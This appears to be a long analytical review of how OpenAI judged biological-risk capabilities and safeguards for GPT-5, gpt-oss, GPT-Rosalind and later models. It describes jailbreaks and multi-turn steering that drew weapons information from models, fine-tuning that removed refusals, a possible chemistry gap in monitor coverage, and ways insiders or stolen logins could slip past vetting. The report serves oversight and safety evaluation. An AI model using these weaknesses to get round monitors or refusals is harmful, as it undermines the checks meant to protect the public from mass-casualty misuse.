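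In the best-known press test, published in October, NBC News used a publicly known jailbreak on four OpenAI models, two of them available in ChatGPT. *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (NBC News, 2025) reports hundreds of responses with dangerous information. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1238* lists the models as o4-mini, GPT-5-mini, and two open-weight models, which OpenAI cannot monitor once people have downloaded them. Abdullahi's *OpenAI Models Caught Handing Out Weapons Instructions* (2025) includes explosives, chemical weapons and biological agents among the requested material.

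Of these, GPT-5-mini is the most relevant to SAG's finding. If it was the reasoning version, it ran under the same monitors as gpt-5-thinking and had scored slightly better than the larger model on both of OpenAI's tests of safety training. A public jailbreak should have been among the easiest for OpenAI to block. The full gpt-5-thinking is not among the models NBC News listed as defeated, which is some evidence in its favor.

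The safeguards may also have a gap in chemistry that OpenAI did not discuss. The High label covers both biology and chemistry, but the first monitor checks for biology content, and the second assigns content to categories of biological threat. A request about a chemical weapon might therefore never reach the second monitor. OpenAI screens some API output for chemical risks, but the card includes no test of how well any monitor detects chemical content. SAG still found the safeguards sufficient for both kinds of risk.

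### What users got from ChatGPT

In July 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of users around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons in the summer of 2025. According to *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026), the newspaper's sources for this included current and former employees of AI companies. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate".

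OpenAI banned these users but did not notify the authorities. It told the newspaper that it refers cases to the police when it considers them credible, real-world dangers. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* adds that some people received step-by-step guides that employees said a high school biology student could follow.

These reports partly support OpenAI's case, because its enforcement system noticed the users and they lost their accounts. They also partly count against it, because some users had already received answers that the model and the monitors should have stopped, if the answers fell under the biological policy. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the requests concerned poisons. SAG's finding covers only harm that could kill thousands of people, and many poisons would not pose that risk. The reports also refer to ChatGPT in general, so some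 of the answers may have come from models without the High safeguards.

OpenAI's response to the most serious cases is harder to assess. The GPT-5 card lists possible reports to the police among OpenAI's reasons for considering the risk of new jailbreaks sufficiently minimized. If OpenAI reported none of these hundreds of users, either none posed a credible danger or it sets a very high bar for "extreme cases".

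The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* reports that OpenAI's internal tests had shown by 2024 that extended questioning could draw increasingly dangerous biological guidance out of ChatGPT. Cisco researchers later got past the safeguards of 15 models from five developers by steering conversations step by step, with success rates from 8% to 88%. That range doesn't show how well GPT-5 in particular resists this method. Still, OpenAI had reason to study the risk of gradual leaks directly before SAG accepted it based on an hour-long quiz.

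### No published review of the finding

Under the framework, OpenAI should review its finding if there is reasonable evidence that safeguards are not working as expected. By the end of October 2025, the company had the institute's reports, NBC's results with GPT-5-mini, anything found through the bounty, and its own records of users who asked about weapons. Some of this seems to meet that condition.

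OpenAI's card for GPT-5 contains no revised finding. The company later edited the card, but the only section it marked as new, from April 2026, is about how well monitors can follow the model's written reasoning. The September account describes repairs to the safeguards and does not address whether SAG revisited its August conclusion. The framework does not require OpenAI to publish such a review, so SAG may have done one internally.

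According to The Decoder, the Journal found that employees kept discovering problematic answers after GPT-5's release, and that OpenAI nevertheless lowered the model's risk rating in the fall of 2025. The Next Web, summarizing the same investigation, mentions only that OpenAI rated GPT-5 High. The system card still lists gpt-5-thinking as a model OpenAI treats as High. If OpenAI did lower the rating, it could have dropped the requirement for High safeguards on a model already in general use. The card contains no new test results that would justify doing so.

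## gpt-oss: an open-weight model judged below High

On 5 August 2025, two days before GPT-5, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b. Both are open-weight models, so anyone can download the weights, change them and run the models privately. The larger one fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. SAG found gpt-oss-120b to be below High in biology, so OpenAI did not have to show that any safeguards were sufficient.

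OpenAI could hardly have made the same case for gpt-oss as for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, which relied on monitors, account bans and quick repairs. All of these require OpenAI to be running the model. An open-weight model has only the refusals trained into it, and users can train those away. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that attackers could do this or "directly optimize for harm", and that OpenAI could then neither add protections nor revoke access.

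The release therefore depended on the capability finding. A mistake would also be permanent, since OpenAI cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded.

### Training the model to do its worst

OpenAI first tested gpt-oss-120b in the form it planned to release, and the model scored below the indicative thresholds for High. Those scores are weak evidence of what an attacker could get from the model after retraining it, so OpenAI retrained the model itself in a study by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

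The study simulates an attacker who has machine-learning expertise, strong training infrastructure, relevant biological data and a large computing budget, such as millions of dollars. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could give it a lot of further training (fine-tuning). The researchers used OpenAI's own system for training reasoning models, which few attackers could match.

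OpenAI's researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced its refusal rate on them to nearly zero with little loss of general ability. They then trained it to use a web browser for biology questions and gave it specialist data, including exercises in finding errors in laboratory procedures, the skill in which the model was furthest behind human experts.

OpenAI had also tried to limit the model's biological knowledge by filtering hazardous material out of the original training data and roughly halving several biology datasets. The halving does not seem to have helped much, since gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way.

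### Close to o3 on knowledge, well behind in the laboratory

The table gives percentage scores from the study's charts. o3 and the fine-tuned gpt-oss had no refusals and could browse the web. The last column shows the best score among three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which had no browser and no extra training.

| Test | Human experts | o3 | gpt-oss-120b as released, no browser | gpt-oss-120b fine-tuned for biology | Best other open model |
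|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | 80 (consensus) | 76.9 | 68.0 | 75.7 | 74.6 |
| Long-form questions on biological threats | About 20 | 72.0 | 0.0 (it refused) | 71.5 | 76.8 |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 42 (median), 54 (consensus) | 39.2 | 26.5 | 28.2 | 23.8 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4 (80th percentile) | 32.2 | 23.0 | 25.7 | 18.4 |

The fine-tuned model was about as good as o3 on tacit knowledge and the long-form questions. (In the study's text it is a point ahead of o3 on tacit knowledge, but in the chart it is 1.2 points behind, and the model card also ranks o3 first.) The model was much weaker at working out why an experiment had failed, scoring 11 points below o3 and 14 below the median expert on ProtocolQA.

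The results of outside tests were less clear-cut. On four sets of questions from SecureBio, the fine-tuned model on average scored close to o3 and about three to five points above DeepSeek R1 with a browser. SecureBio also tested the models by hand and on longer tasks. In OpenAI's summary of all this work, gpt-oss was below o3 in "overall reliability and depth".

SAG reviewed the testing and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High even after this fine-tuning. According to the model card, the model did not meet the indicative thresholds for debugging complex protocols, and it reads only text, which limits its use for laboratory problems that require visual information.

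The low troubleshooting scores are good evidence for SAG's conclusion, but they depend on how well OpenAI drew out the model's abilities. All the extra training raised the ProtocolQA score by less than two points. The model may have been near its limit, or the training may not have taught this skill very well. Wallace and colleagues concede that they may have fallen short of the model's maximum, because their datasets were fairly small and their tools basic. They also think restoring the filtered material through further training might produce gains. "Worst-case" therefore slightly overstates what they measured, though the study is far more informative than a test of the released model alone.

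### What METR was asked, and what it told SAG

OpenAI had three outside reviewers examine the method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR made 17 recommendations, which went to both OpenAI's researchers and SAG. In October, METR (2025) published an account of its review, a rare public record of outside advice to SAG.

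In this review, OpenAI accepted only recommendations that were relevant to catastrophic risk and concerned either drawing out dangerous capabilities or adding tests. The work also had to be feasible in 14 business days with data OpenAI could obtain, which ruled out a long laboratory trial with novices, for example. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights.

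METR also worked mostly from material on a different model. OpenAI gave the reviewers a draft of the study, details of the training data, and transcripts and early results from o4-mini after the same kind of fine-tuning. It then took their comments into account when it ran the experiments on gpt-oss. METR therefore checked the method but did not endorse the finding that gpt-oss was below High.

METR marked six of its recommendations as highly urgent. This is how it described OpenAI's response to them:

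| Recommendation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Check that ProtocolQA gives reliable results | Replaced a version that had overstated performance and retested every model |
| Fine-tune on data more like ProtocolQA | Added procedures with deliberate errors to the training data |
| Show how scores change with more computing power at test time | Published this for one evaluation |
| State what the simulated attacker has in computing power, expertise and data | Defined this in the study |
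| Separate failures caused by refusals from lack of ability | Published results for a version trained only to stop refusing |
| Set out and justify clear criteria for High | Explained why it used ProtocolQA, but did not publish criteria |

METR concentrated on ProtocolQA because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline, so a High classification seemed to depend heavily on it. If ProtocolQA was faulty, or if gpt-oss did badly on it only because it lacked practice, SAG's finding would have been much weaker. OpenAI addressed both possibilities, which was probably the review's most valuable achievement.

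The three reviewers together made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they considered highly urgent, and published its reasons for declining the other three:

- One was to let the model make several attempts and keep the best, on every test. OpenAI had tried this on some tests and expected little more from repeating it on the rest.
- Another was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI replied that the test gave a unique signal, and that wider changes to the criteria were out of scope for this release.
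- The last was to measure what an attacker could achieve with a closed model and an open one together, using the open model wherever the closed one refuses. OpenAI said that closed models rarely refuse the harmless questions it uses as stand-ins, so the test would show little.

The reason for declining the last proposal is sound, but the risk remains unmeasured. Someone could ask a stronger closed model every question it will answer and use gpt-oss for the rest. OpenAI cannot measure how much that would help by using harmless questions, because a closed model refuses the dangerous ones.

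METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six of its urgent items. METR counted eight of the 17 recommendations as implemented and reported that OpenAI counted nine. The counts may differ because METR marked the request for clear criteria as only partially addressed.

That request matters most for judging SAG. When METR raised it again after the release, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for High in biology. Setting thresholds before testing would make it harder to change them after seeing the scores. But OpenAI did not tell METR what the thresholds were, why it had chosen them or how it had registered them, so METR could not check whether gpt-oss had stayed below them.

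METR wrote its account under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review and approve it. METR says that its conclusions did not change, but that OpenAI had it remove a comparison between the published study and an earlier draft. The comparison concerned the criteria for High.

### Was o3 the right yardstick?

In the study's comparison with closed models, gpt-oss is below High because o3 is below High and the fine-tuned gpt-oss is on the whole no better than o3. SAG had judged o3 below High in April. By August, however, OpenAI was treating ChatGPT agent as High as a precaution, although the agent was only modestly better than o3 at biology. OpenAI then did the same with gpt-5-thinking, which was roughly equal to o3.

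Wallace and colleagues say the agent's label makes testing gpt-oss for biology "especially important", but they did not include the agent in their comparison. If SAG could no longer rule out that a model slightly better than o3 was High, a model slightly worse than o3 had little safety margin.

OpenAI has said publicly that no single comparison decides a model's classification. The study leaves the final decision to "a holistic process" that considers test results, threat models and available safeguards, and OpenAI gave METR the same answer when asked for its criteria. OpenAI had also never claimed to have proof that the agent was High, so the two labels do not strictly contradict each other.

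The troubleshooting scores support OpenAI's judgment better than the comparison with o3 does. gpt-oss fell well short of the median expert's score on ProtocolQA, whereas o3 came close to it, so SAG's finding is easier to accept for gpt-oss than for o3. But OpenAI had treated other models as High despite low scores. For example, gpt-5-thinking beat o3 by only one point on TroubleshootingBench, so on the study's figures it would also have missed OpenAI's 36.4% threshold.

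The clearest difference between gpt-oss and the other two models is how much would have been lost by taking precautions. Treating a hosted model as High means adding monitors and refusing some legitimate questions. For an open-weight model, the only dependable precaution is to keep the weights private, which gives up all the benefits of the release. It can therefore be rational to release an open-weight model despite a chance of High capability that would justify safeguards on a hosted model.

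Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, estimated about a 25% chance that gpt-oss-120b would in hindsight count as High. Greenblatt still thought releasing it made people safer on balance.

That is an argument about whether to release, though, and High is supposed to describe what a model can do, however hard it is to safeguard. There is also a strong case for being stricter with open weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that capability triggers for such models should be more conservative, because developers have so few controls after release. Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open weights, helped produce the framework. OpenAI seems to have done the reverse in the summer of 2025, when it gave the benefit of the doubt to the one model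 it could not monitor.

### The argument from other open models

OpenAI also asked whether releasing gpt-oss would make open-weight models in general much more dangerous in biology. It concluded that it would not, because on most tests at least one existing open model scored at or near gpt-oss's level. OpenAI first used DeepSeek R1 as its main comparison, and its case grew stronger when Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during the work. Since SAG had found gpt-oss below High, OpenAI did not need to use the framework's marginal-risk clause to relax its safeguards.

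The comparison was probably unfair to gpt-oss, because the rival models had no fine-tuning or browser. With both, they might have scored higher and made OpenAI's model look less exceptional. General benchmarks also support OpenAI's case, since the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked gpt-oss-120b behind both DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 235B, according to VentureBeat.

But gpt-oss was ahead in troubleshooting, the skill that mattered most. Existing open models already had plenty of biological knowledge, and weak troubleshooting was the main evidence that gpt-oss was below High. On TroubleshootingBench, both the released and the fine-tuned versions beat all three rivals by a statistically significant margin. gpt-oss is also much easier to run than Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, compared with 117 billion for gpt-oss. The study compares only test scores and acknowledges that ease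 of use could make a difference.

Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had chosen the right pair of tests, an absolute limit at High and a relative one against other open models, provided that failing either would have stopped the release. He worried that developers could each release a model slightly better than the best open model available, which would then become the baseline for the next release.

The TroubleshootingBench scores show how quickly small gains could add up. As released and without a browser, gpt-oss scored 4.6 points more than the best rival open model. Two more gains of that size would bring open models level with o3, and a third would take them past OpenAI's threshold. OpenAI had used the same reasoning in July to justify caution over ChatGPT agent.

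Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that developers must consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could reach High or Critical without any obvious jump. They expect that even small open models may reach High if progress continues at a similar pace, and that safe releases will then need new methods, such as ways to stop users from training a model for particular tasks. For now, guarding against a gradual rise in risk depends on the absolute limit, and OpenAI has kept most of that limit private for biology.

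## GPT-Rosalind: biology models offered through trusted access

In 2025 OpenAI promised vetted researchers a model less restricted than ChatGPT agent or GPT-5, and called the added risk minimal. On 16 April 2026 it launched GPT-Rosalind, the first in a series of models for biology and drug discovery. The safety of these models depends mainly on who uses them, so SAG had to judge a different kind of safeguard.

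### From a few American companies to university labs

At first, only qualified enterprise customers in the United States could apply for access, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). The drug makers Amgen and Moderna were among the early users.

OpenAI announced two more routes to access at the end of May in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. Under the Rosalind Biodefense program, it pays for access for developers building defenses such as outbreak models and early detection systems. One of them, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, makes software that checks orders for synthetic DNA. OpenAI also began admitting selected public-health and biodefense teams from the US and allied governments. Its partners include Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which works on vaccines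 against epidemic diseases.

GPT-Rosalind-5.5 followed in June. OpenAI opened the program to eligible organizations worldwide on 11 September. On 15 October, *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced sponsored access for academic labs. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) is dated 30 October.

OpenAI widened access in steps, as the Preparedness Framework suggests. But its September notice includes no findings from the first five months, such as how many applicants OpenAI had refused or how many users it had removed, so outsiders can't tell whether the results of one stage justified the next.

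### How an organization qualifies

OpenAI vets organizations, and each approved organization chooses which of its people may use the model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), an applicant must show a legitimate mission in the life sciences or a related field, a credible use for the model, proper oversight of its research, and the ability to control who has access. OpenAI also verifies that non-government applicants are real businesses and screens them for compliance problems. Government applicants have a separate route for approved work in biosecurity, biodefense and public health.

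Customers must then limit the model to people with a legitimate need, give each person no more access than the work requires, guard against misuse by insiders, and remove users who no longer need the model. These duties matter because OpenAI is relying on a drug company or university to know its own staff.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, an undated help page, customers may use GPT-Rosalind only for internal work by authorized staff and may not build it into products for outsiders. This rule fixes a weakness in the GPT-5 release, where developers' apps could pass strangers' messages to the model. An organization also needs separate approval to use GPT-Rosalind through the API.

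The help page describes two tiers of access. Discovery uses the 5.5 model and is for everyday work such as reviewing literature, analyzing data and planning experiments. Research is for "frontier biological work" and requires a further review. It is the only tier that includes the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research. In large corporate workspaces, that model is off by default for the first two weeks, until an administrator enables it.

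OpenAI monitors Discovery more strictly than Research, which requires a harder review for access. This makes sense if the review is reliable, since a well-vetted virologist will ask many questions that look alarming. But someone who wrongly passes the review gets the strongest model with lighter monitoring.

### What the model answers, and what OpenAI no longer blocks

| | ChatGPT agent and GPT-5's main reasoning model | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 |
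|---|---|---|
| Users | General public | Approved people at approved organizations |
| Help with biological weapons | Trained to refuse | Trained to refuse |
| Sophisticated dual-use biology | General answers only | Trained not to refuse |
| Automated monitors that block answers | Yes | No |
| Review of suspicious use, with loss of access | Yes | Yes, taking the customer's approved purpose into account |

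OpenAI calls trusted access the "primary safeguard" for GPT-Rosalind-5.5. The model still refuses malicious requests that would meaningfully enable a biological weapon, and it keeps the cybersecurity safeguards of GPT-5.5, the general model OpenAI trained it from. OpenAI also bans some research that is legal but especially risky. *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI's action plan from June, excludes from the approved uses dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more harmful or better at spreading. The system card describes no specific training to refuse such work, so this ban may depend largely on customers' honesty and on monitoring.

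Because of these changes, part of the argument OpenAI made for ChatGPT agent doesn't apply to GPT-Rosalind. That argument relied on an attacker having to find a universal jailbreak, but an attacker with a GPT-Rosalind account needs only a believable scientific reason to get answers to dual-use questions.

The model's own refusals are therefore the only thing that can stop it from answering a request, and evidence from another OpenAI model suggests that such refusals are imperfect. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that this general model, without OpenAI's API-level safeguards, occasionally gave potentially hazardous information, such as analysis of the pandemic potential of viral mutations. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to be more forthcoming about biology, so there is little reason to expect it to be stricter.

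OpenAI still looks for misuse after the model has answered, using automated classifiers, patterns in the behavior of an account or organization, information from the customer and, "where available", specialist review. It can ask the customer questions, narrow their access or revoke it. Knowing the customer's approved purpose helps, because a cancer lab that starts asking about respiratory viruses stands out more than an anonymous ChatGPT user asking the same questions.

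OpenAI's review process depends on how the customer has set up the model and what information reaches OpenAI. The card does not specify which setups give reviewers less information. If an attack takes weeks or months to prepare, reviewers who discover misuse late may still have time to act, but experts may need less time to prepare.

### How capable the models are

OpenAI's card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 contains a firmer capability finding than its cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. OpenAI reports that the model's biological results "met our threshold for High capability" but fell below the threshold for Critical. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI uses its older wording and says it is "treating" the launch as High. If the firmer statement is right, SAG could not excuse gaps in the safeguards by arguing that the model might not be High.

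GPT-Rosalind-5.5 matched or beat GPT-5.5 on every biological risk test except a set of virology troubleshooting questions. OpenAI had not trained it specifically on virology or on creating biological threats, and on those subjects it did worse than GPT-5.5 Pro, a version of GPT-5.5 that uses roughly ten times as much computing power to answer. Its main attraction for someone interested in dangerous viruses would therefore be that it refuses fewer questions.

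Most approved users are trained scientists, so it matters more whether the model approaches Critical, the level that concerns help to experts. Two of OpenAI's tests measure design skills relevant to that level.

In one test, the model gets five similar proteins designed to attach to the same target and has to pick the only one that does. Standard prediction software rates all five highly, so its scores can't be used to identify the right one. OpenAI built the test from laboratory results on 43 target proteins and set the threshold for concern at 50% correct, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing.

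OpenAI chose 50% because errors compound over a project. A project with four such steps in a row, and one attempt at each, would succeed 0.2% of the time at the guessing rate and 6% at the threshold. A real laboratory can repeat a failed step or test all five proteins, so a model that reaches the threshold would mainly save time and money rather than make an impossible project possible.

In the other test, the model designs DNA to bind strongly to 11 proteins that control gene activity. OpenAI compared the designs with those of a simple, free program and would have been concerned if the model's had beaten the program's in 80% of comparisons. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored significantly below that level. This is reassuring about one narrow skill, though an expert could use the model together with the free program.

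For GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI kept the four older tests of laboratory and biological risk knowledge and replaced the two design tests with four others:

- predicting whether altered shells of a virus used in gene therapy will still package DNA;
- predicting how a human signaling protein functions;
- a screen concerning how coronaviruses enter cells through the receptor ACE2;
- a test on the joint evolution of plasmids, which are small loops of DNA found in bacteria, and the viruses that infect bacteria.

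Three of the four tests involve viruses, so they are closer to the danger OpenAI analyzed in 2025, the modification of a known respiratory virus. Trust-based access again comes first among the addendum's safeguards.

### SAG's finding in June

According to the system card, SAG "approved the safeguards plan" for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and found that it "sufficiently mitigates the associated risks of severe harm". This wording is close to the framework's standard and makes clear that SAG reviewed the release.

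The evidence for GPT-Rosalind's safeguards is much thinner than for ChatGPT agent's. OpenAI's card describes the safeguards but includes no measurements of how well they work. It gives no refusal rate for requests for help with weapons, no red-team results, and no recall for the classifiers that look for misuse afterward. It also reports no attempt to test the vetting, such as having testers apply on behalf of an invented company.

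Unlike the cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, the GPT-Rosalind card has no section on residual risk, so readers get the conclusion without the reasons for it. SAG may have seen far more in the internal Safeguards Report, but the public evidence shows that the plan is sensible without showing whether it works.

### The case for giving scientists access

Safeguards for the general public hinder legitimate research. SecureBio tested OpenAI models newer than GPT-5.4 and found that they regularly redirected dual-use questions toward less hazardous answers. This is appropriate when the user is unknown, but a scientist developing a vaccine against a dangerous virus may need the details that the model leaves out.

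Refusing such scientists also does little to stop attackers who have other options, such as stripping the refusals from open-weight models. A law-abiding laboratory may be unable or unwilling to do this. OpenAI argues in its action plan that trusted institutions should be able to build defenses before less responsible people can use similar capabilities for harm. A separate program also lets OpenAI serve researchers without making ChatGPT less strict.

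GPT-Rosalind seems useful for research. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2% on a private test of working out how changes to a laboratory procedure affect the result, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.5. In a test on unpublished genetic data from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, the first GPT-Rosalind made ten attempts at predicting what RNA sequences do. The best attempt ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts.

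The benefits for biodefense are still mostly expectations. When OpenAI announced the program, Livermore was "examining" how AI could help and Fourth Eon was looking forward to testing the model. In medicine, Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) noted that no drug wholly discovered or designed by AI had yet passed phase 3 trials, the large studies that normally precede approval. Claims about the benefits so far should therefore be modest, though a tool for early research could hardly have produced an approved drug within months.

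### The case for caution

Trusted access does little to stop misuse by someone who works at an approved organization. In 2010 the FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefense laboratory had sent the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. Someone like that would pass any check on the employer and would have the training, equipment and plausible reasons for access that most attackers lack. OpenAI requires customers to control insider risk but has not explained how it checks that they do.

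Someone who stole an approved user's login would benefit from that user's good reputation. The identity checks and access controls that OpenAI requires make this harder. A sudden change in the questions might also reveal the theft, but a careful thief could avoid one by asking questions close to the user's normal work.

Vetting may also become harder as the program grows. OpenAI can closely examine a few large drug companies, which have their own security departments. But university labs have frequent turnover of students and visitors, and small foreign companies may be hard to verify. OpenAI does treat each academic lab as a separate applicant, so a university email address is not enough.

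All three dangers involve people who have some expertise, or at least the resources to pose as experts. SecureBio tested general models and concluded that their potential to help expert actors with sophisticated planning "remains a critical biosecurity consideration". GPT-Rosalind gives experts more help than those models do.

### Is the added risk minimal?

The 2025 claim depends on four quantities. Let *N* be the number of users, *q* the fraction who want to cause mass harm, *a* the share of those users' dangerous questions that the system answers, and *s* the fraction of those users who could act on the answers. The danger is roughly proportional to *N* × *q* × *a* × *s*.

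More than 900 million people use OpenAI's free services each week, according to its action plan. If *a* is 0.024, the illustrative failure rate for ChatGPT agent on difficult prompts, then *N* × *a* is 21.6 million for the public service. If GPT-Rosalind has 10,000 users and answers everything they ask, *a* is 1 and *N* × *a* is 10,000, about 2,200 times lower. By this measure alone, the program adds almost nothing to the public service's total.

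But approved users are far more able to act on what they learn. If all of them could, compared with one in 10,000 members of the public, *s* would be 10,000 times higher. Vetting would then have to make malicious intent about five times rarer than among the public for the program's risk to match that of the public service, and about 46 times rarer for it to be a tenth as high.

These inputs are guesses, and *a* should be below 1 because the model refuses openly malicious requests. Good vetting could plausibly achieve a 46-fold reduction, since very few people who want to cause mass harm work at an approved laboratory or could get into one. The claim of minimal risk was therefore reasonable for the small release of April 2026. But it depends almost entirely on the quality of the vetting, and OpenAI has published its vetting rules but no results. The risk also grows in proportion to the number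 of users, which the June card does not give.

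## Later general models, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI kept replacing the general models behind ChatGPT after GPT-5, at first with largely the same safeguards. The *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), published with GPT-5.2 on 11 December, describes the safety approach as "largely the same" as for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 followed.

The monitoring changed more with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that came before GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's earlier monitors read text, but for this model it added activation classifiers, which monitor numerical patterns inside the model as it writes. If the patterns suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it. These patterns differ between models, so OpenAI must retrain the classifiers for each one and can't reuse them as it reused the agent's monitors for GPT-5.

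| Model | Released | Biological designation | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026, before GPT-6 Astra | Treated as High | Activation classifiers added to the existing monitors |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Treated as High, as a precaution | Built on those of GPT-5.6 Sol, with new training against jailbreaks and new tests |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September 2026 | Treated as High | Carried over from the GPT-5.6 models, with refusals and jailbreak resistance tested again |
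| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November 2026 | High | Refusals of high-risk requests adjusted before release |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions SAG briefly. OpenAI writes that the internal Safeguards Report informed SAG's recommendation and leadership's determination "that these safeguards are sufficient for Astra's public launch". It used the same sentence 19 days later for GPT-6 Sol and Luna. Both findings cover biology and cybersecurity together, so readers cannot tell whether SAG found the safeguards weaker in one area than in the other. OpenAI credits SAG with one capability finding, that GPT-6 Sol and Luna are below Critical in cybersecurity. For biology, it writes only that "we" reached the conclusion.

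### Still a precaution in September 2026

By the time of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI was publishing an indicative threshold for each of its four tests of High biological capability, which it had not done for ChatGPT agent. Astra refused many of the questions, so its scores depend on how refusals count. If *c* is the share of questions the model answers correctly and *r* the share it refuses, OpenAI's adjusted score is *c* + *r*, which counts every refusal as correct and gives an upper bound. SecureBio, in its own tests, leaves refusals out, which gives *c*/(1 − *r*). The last column below applies SecureBio's method to OpenAI's results. All figures are percentages.

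| Test | Threshold | Astra, unadjusted | Refusals counted as correct | Refusals left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31 | 55.8 | 63.1 | 60.2 |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 54 | 41.4 | 45.4 | 43.1 |
| Tacit knowledge | 80 | 63.3 | 90.0 | 86.4 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4 | 48.4 | 63.5 | 57.0 |

Correcting for refusals matters most on the 60-question tacit knowledge test, where the scores imply 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and six wrong answers. Astra exceeds two of the four thresholds on its unadjusted scores and three with either correction.

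These results are much stronger than those from 2025, when o3 and the fine-tuned gpt-oss both missed the threshold on TroubleshootingBench. Yet OpenAI concluded only that Astra should be "precautionarily treated as High", and added that laboratory studies might change this. OpenAI had been unsure whether ChatGPT agent's results were good enough. Most of Astra's were, but OpenAI now doubted whether written tests predict what a novice can do in a laboratory. That doubt is reasonable, given how little AI helped novices in the laboratory trial published in February 2026, though its participants used models from mid-2025.

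It is unclear whether OpenAI has dropped the precautionary label and, if so, when. In the Astra card, OpenAI says it "determined" that the model reaches High, then explains a few paragraphs later that the label is a precaution. The GPT-Rosalind-5.5 card mixed firm and cautious wording in the same way in June. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI again "determined" that the GPT-6.2 models meet the threshold, but this doesn't show that the label was dropped, since the Astra card has an equivalent sentence and still describes the label as a precaution.

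OpenAI also has no published rule for combining the four tests. GPT-6 Luna met two of the thresholds and missed the other two, and OpenAI also treated it as High. Two of the three tests that Astra passed may be close to saturated, leaving strong models little room to improve, and OpenAI is considering retiring both. That would leave only virology troubleshooting and ProtocolQA, and Astra passed one and failed the other.

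OpenAI reported a ProtocolQA score of 43% for o3 in April 2025. Astra scored 41.4% some 17 months later, although it was far better at virology troubleshooting and on TroubleshootingBench. The settings were not identical, but a large improvement would still have shown. Fixing published procedures may be unusually hard for these models, or the test may still have faults that keep scores down, even after the correction that METR prompted. OpenAI placed gpt-oss below High partly because of its low ProtocolQA score. Astra missed the same threshold and still counts as High, so missing it was weaker evidence for placing gpt-oss below High than it seemed at the time.

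### How far the models are from Critical

OpenAI judged that Astra was below the Critical level in biology after giving it four tests of biological design, which OpenAI later also used for GPT-Rosalind-6. All four use laboratory results as the correct answers, and three use previously unpublished data.

| What the model has to predict | Threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
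| How well altered shells of a gene-therapy virus package DNA (rank correlation) | 0.600 | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.534 |
| How changes to a human signaling protein affect its function (*R*²) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Which coronaviruses enter which animals' cells (composite score) | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| How plasmids and the viruses of bacteria evolve together (lower is better) | 9.40 | 11.35 | 12.58 | 12.9 |

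The models came closest to the threshold on the first test. A simple method based on a freely available protein model scores 0.288, and Astra's score was about three quarters of the way from there to the threshold. But the scores don't show a steady climb toward Critical, because all three models scored almost the same on that test, and both GPT-6 models did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on the last one.

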